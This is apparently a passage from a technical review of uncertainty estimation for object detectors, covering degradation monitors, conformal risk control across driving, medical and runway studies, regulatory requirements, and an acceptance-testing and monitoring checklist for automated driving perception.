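Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, replaced confidence with a separate monitor of image quality. They point out that a badly degraded image may produce no detections, which software can easily mistake for an empty scene. Their monitor is a small network attached to the detector's features. It learns to place images with the same kind of degradation close together, whatever the images show. A new image's distance from the average clean image serves as a warning signal.

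On COCO images with the strongest corruption, the monitor separated clean from degraded images with an AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 77.7% for the best confidence-based signal. With the mildest corruption, the monitor reached 88.6%, while the confidence-based signal reached about 53%, barely better than chance. The confidence scores came from another detector, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the gap is large. Results in real snow, fog and rain ranged from 64% to 97%. The monitor does not predict whether the detector will fail, and by design it shouldn't react to an unfamiliar object in a sharp image.

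### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods use errors on held-out data to set a threshold or safety margin with a guaranteed average error rate. Calibrated scores let a system weigh the consequences of different errors when making decisions, and conformal methods complement them by limiting how often a particular error happens. Conformal methods don't need calibrated scores. Applying the same Platt scaling to all scores also shifts the conformal threshold, so the detector keeps the same boxes.

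Taylor and colleagues use a version called conformal risk control to limit missed objects. For each threshold τ, they calculate R(τ), the average share of objects per image that the detector misses on n calibration images. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of misses they are willing to accept. With 99 images and α = 0.20, R(τ) can be at most 0.192. The small correction allows for the limited number of images.

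The expected share of missed objects in a new image is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same source. Calibration images from clear days and a new image from a foggy night are not exchangeable.

Taylor and colleagues tested the method with YOLOv8x, a convolutional detector, on two sets of real driving images, with α = 0.20.

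| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each type of bad weather | Same weather | 0.19 | 1.6–6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | All weather types together | 0.25 | – |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 0.28–0.36 | – |
| BDD100K, night | Same night conditions | within 0.20 | 43–117 |

The guarantee failed at night with the daytime threshold but held with thresholds set from night images. These lower thresholds found more objects in the dark but produced up to 117 false alarms per image, and the detector could still miss a fifth of the objects. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

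Medical imaging has the same trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) uses conformal risk control to limit the share of lung nodules that a detector misses in a CT scan. Taylor and colleagues report that a 10% target gave a sensitivity of 91.35% with 2.25 false alarms per scan when the labels were nodules that at least three readers had marked. On a set where readers agreed less, there were 118 false alarms per scan, more than a radiologist could reasonably check.

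Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. Sandireddy set thresholds for a 5% miss rate over all images with fire or smoke, and both detectors met it. They still missed over 8% of smoke-only images, but images with both fire and smoke were easier and brought the average down. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images were arguably the most important. Separate thresholds for each group would restore the guarantee, but choosing the right threshold would require identifying an image's group before detecting what is in it.

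Other conformal methods add a margin around each box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) calculates a margin for each of the four box coordinates. If each margin may fail 10% of the time, the whole box is right at least 60% of the time, since the failures can add up to 40%. Measured coverage was 69% to 75% on three driving datasets. Making the margins wider for uncertain boxes and narrower for the others gave tighter boxes at slightly lower coverage. For one dataset, the detector came from elsewhere but the calibration data apparently came from the dataset itself, so the result doesn't show what happens when the margins are out of date.

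*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) found that detectors with a mean AP of 97% to 98% often failed to enclose the whole runway. Later steps of a landing system need the whole runway, so the boxes need these margins. The margins don't help when the detector misses an object entirely, because there is no box to expand.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* limits errors in the confidence threshold, the boxes and the class labels together. In one group of its configurations, about 26 boxes per image remained, and each box had 12 to 23 possible class labels on average, which is too many to be of much use to a planner.

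Studies outside object detection show that the guarantees can fail. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) set its margins on synthetic images, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was 80.4% and 66.0% on two sets of real images. The paper restored coverage by setting the margins on synthetic images that a network had altered to look real. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee can fail even when the images look the same, if a disease is more common in one hospital's patients than in another's.

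### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not mention calibration. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers set and justify their own acceptance criteria under this standard. Those who rely on confidence scores therefore have to decide how accurate the scores need to be, based on the action that depends on them.

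### An acceptance test

The test should cover the complete system, since tracking, fusion and thresholds all change how the system responds to a score. The limits below are examples, and the team has to set its own before it sees the results.

1. Freeze the detector, prompts, filtering steps, calibrator, thresholds and tracker, and write down the conditions in which the system may operate.
2. Have the people responsible for safety choose the cost ratio, and repeat the test with half and double that ratio. For a ratio of 20, the thresholds are 0.048, 0.091 and 0.024. If the system's behaviour changes drastically between them, the choice needs a much better justification.
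3. Collect new recordings from many places and count encounters with people, not frames. If the system detects all of 300 independent pedestrians in time, the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A single miss in 300 is not enough to support that claim.
4. Measure calibration in the range around the decision threshold, for example from 0.02 to 0.10, for all boxes and for each important group.
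5. Report missed objects separately for each group, and include those that never had a box.
6. Count false alarms per hour after tracking, because a driver who brakes for nothing several times a day will switch the system off.
7. Test in bad weather, with unfamiliar objects among familiar ones, and on empty roads. Check what the system does after it rejects an image, since a rejection is only useful if there is a safe fallback.

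A low average calibration error should not make up for a failure on any of these points.

### Monitoring and refitting

Most monitoring data are unlabeled, but a team can still track the number of boxes per image, the distribution of scores, the share of rejected images and how often camera and LiDAR disagree. Sudden changes in these measures are a reason to look closer, but precision can change even when scores remain stable.

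Labels have to come from two kinds of samples. The first is a sample of boxes near the decision threshold. If 400 independent boxes have a mean score of 0.05, about 20 should contain a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of about 4. Finding 35 would be strong evidence that the scores have become too low. The second is a random sample of images, including images without detections, because reviewing boxes doesn't reveal missed objects. Emergency braking events and driver interventions are also worth reviewing, but they are not a random sample and shouldn't go into the precision estimate without a correction.

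The team should decide in advance which results will lead to refitting the calibrator and which to restricting or stopping the system. If precision shifts across all groups, a new calibrator may be enough. If a group of people goes undetected more often, recalibration can't help, and the system should stop operating in the conditions where this happens until a better detector or another sensor can detect them.

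Refitting the calibrator creates a new version of the system, even if the detector is the same. Before release, the team can run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and examine every case where the two versions would have acted differently. The new version then has to pass the acceptance test on recordings not used in the refit.
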